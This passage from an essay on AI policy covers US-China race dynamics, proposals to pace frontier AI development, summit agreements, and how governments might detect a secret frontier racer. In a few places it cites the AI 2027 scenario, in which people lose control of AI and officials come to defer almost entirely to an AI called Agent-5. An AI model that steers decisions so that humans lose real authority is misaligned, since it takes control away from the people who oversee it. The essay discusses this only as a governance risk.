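Diverting chips is harder than this in practice. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, America has 70 percent of the world's AI compute but can easily combine only 50, because the rest is in small clusters or running important services. But researchers would keep finding methods that need fewer chips. A lasting limit would therefore need rules on both chip use and the size of training runs.

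*AI 2027* describes a stronger way to enforce a treaty. The two countries jointly design an AI that always keeps to the treaty's terms, then gradually replace their old chips with ones that can run only that AI. If one side cheats when 30 percent of its chips have been replaced, it has to fight the AI on those chips as well as its rival. But this method requires knowing how to make a superintelligence keep a treaty, so it can't help governments that want an agreement before they build such a system.

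### The proposals of 2026

Dario Amodei's proposals are clearly meant for a world in which the first frontier model matters most. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve AI more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while keeping its chip controls.

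The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait for each generation of models is hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations separate us from a dangerous level of AI, as he optimistically assumes, the waits total 84 days. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days. These totals are the maximum delay, since a company can continue its research with older models while it waits.

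If China didn't slow down too, the legal wait could thus more than erase America's lead, which has averaged seven months. But it would hardly affect how widely AI is used, because a company could sell the new model while it waited. Someone who cared mainly about adoption would therefore have little reason to object to the wait.

Lifland (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, concludes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that America can't make the risk very small on its own. Lifland expects that doing so would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. The pause that the AI Futures Project wants would also show China that America is serious about a deal. If China insists on racing, America should resume development as slowly as it can without losing and try to slow China down.

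Amodei and Lifland both want to stop China from reaching superintelligence first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July plan for a "verified slowdown" that several companies in several countries would share. Larsen, who helped present the plan, hopes to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of one year. The companies could still compete for users during that time.

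In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions the prize. He agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in models becomes military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances should count for so little. If AI became powerful enough to make these irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume America would still control it.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would need adequate safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

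A waiting period that applies to everyone lets the leader stay ahead, but a ceiling lets followers catch up. If an American company reached the ceiling in March and a Chinese one in October, the lead would be gone unless the ceiling had risen in between. A government that expected a decisive lead should therefore much prefer the waiting period. One that wanted wide use could accept a ceiling, as long as it was high enough for AI to do useful work.

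Britain's proposal would require even less of governments. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always control AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These aims are compatible with pursuing any of the three prizes, so many governments could sign, and signing would be weak evidence that a government was willing to give up a lead.

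### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese negotiators have also started with steps that require little sacrifice. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, which used different names for the subject: Washington called it "super intelligence" and Beijing called it AI.

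Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped to build a channel for reporting risks and exchange standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). There, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders still agreed on basic guardrails, and Washington had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting.

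A leader and a follower would probably behave this way if both thought a decisive lead was possible. But Trump may simply dislike international regulation, and Xi may want China to look responsible to other countries. Neither has offered to limit frontier training, so the talks don't yet show how much either would give up for safety.

Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the race ending of *AI 2027*, American commanders remove humans from these decisions in 2028, so the agreement could prevent one step towards disaster. It would do less about officials who keep their formal authority but almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations.

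### The hidden frontier racer

A government could sign a limit, talk only about using AI in hospitals and factories, and secretly train a frontier model. Its public policy would look much the same if it kept to the limit. In both cases, it would build data centres, train engineers and support its AI companies. It might even publish some of its models while keeping the best one for itself.

Official statements are therefore weak evidence. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a worried government puts the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at 20 percent and would hold back if its estimate fell below 10 percent. Suppose a country honestly pursuing wide adoption has a 90 percent chance of declaring that it isn't racing, and a secret racer has an 80 percent chance. The declaration would then lower the government's estimate only from 20 to about 18 percent.

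An inspection could do much more. If it passed 95 percent of honest adopters and only 20 percent of racers, a pass would lower the chance that the inspected country was racing from 20 to 5 percent, enough for that government to stop. Inspectors would need to see what large data centres were doing, and neither country has offered that access.

A government that is honest today can also change its mind next year. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, China begins its big push in mid-2026, and by February 2027 it has 40 percent of its AI compute in one heavily guarded zone. Other governments could look for warning signs such as chips moving from many companies to one site, leading researchers disappearing from public life, and a sudden end to published models. However, a country afraid of spies might do the same things.

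How dangerous a hidden racer would be depends on the prize. Others would have time to respond if they could copy its model within months, or if the racer needed ten years to turn the model into economic and military strength. They might not have time if using AI to speed up AI research turned a few months of secret work into a decisive lead. In that case, even a 5 percent chance of cheating could be too much for a government less worried about losing control of its own AI than the one Katzke and Futerman describe.

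Chinese officials also can't easily tell whether American companies are preparing a product or trying to win the race. The US government says it wants market share, but the companies keep some of their best models private and use them to improve the next ones.
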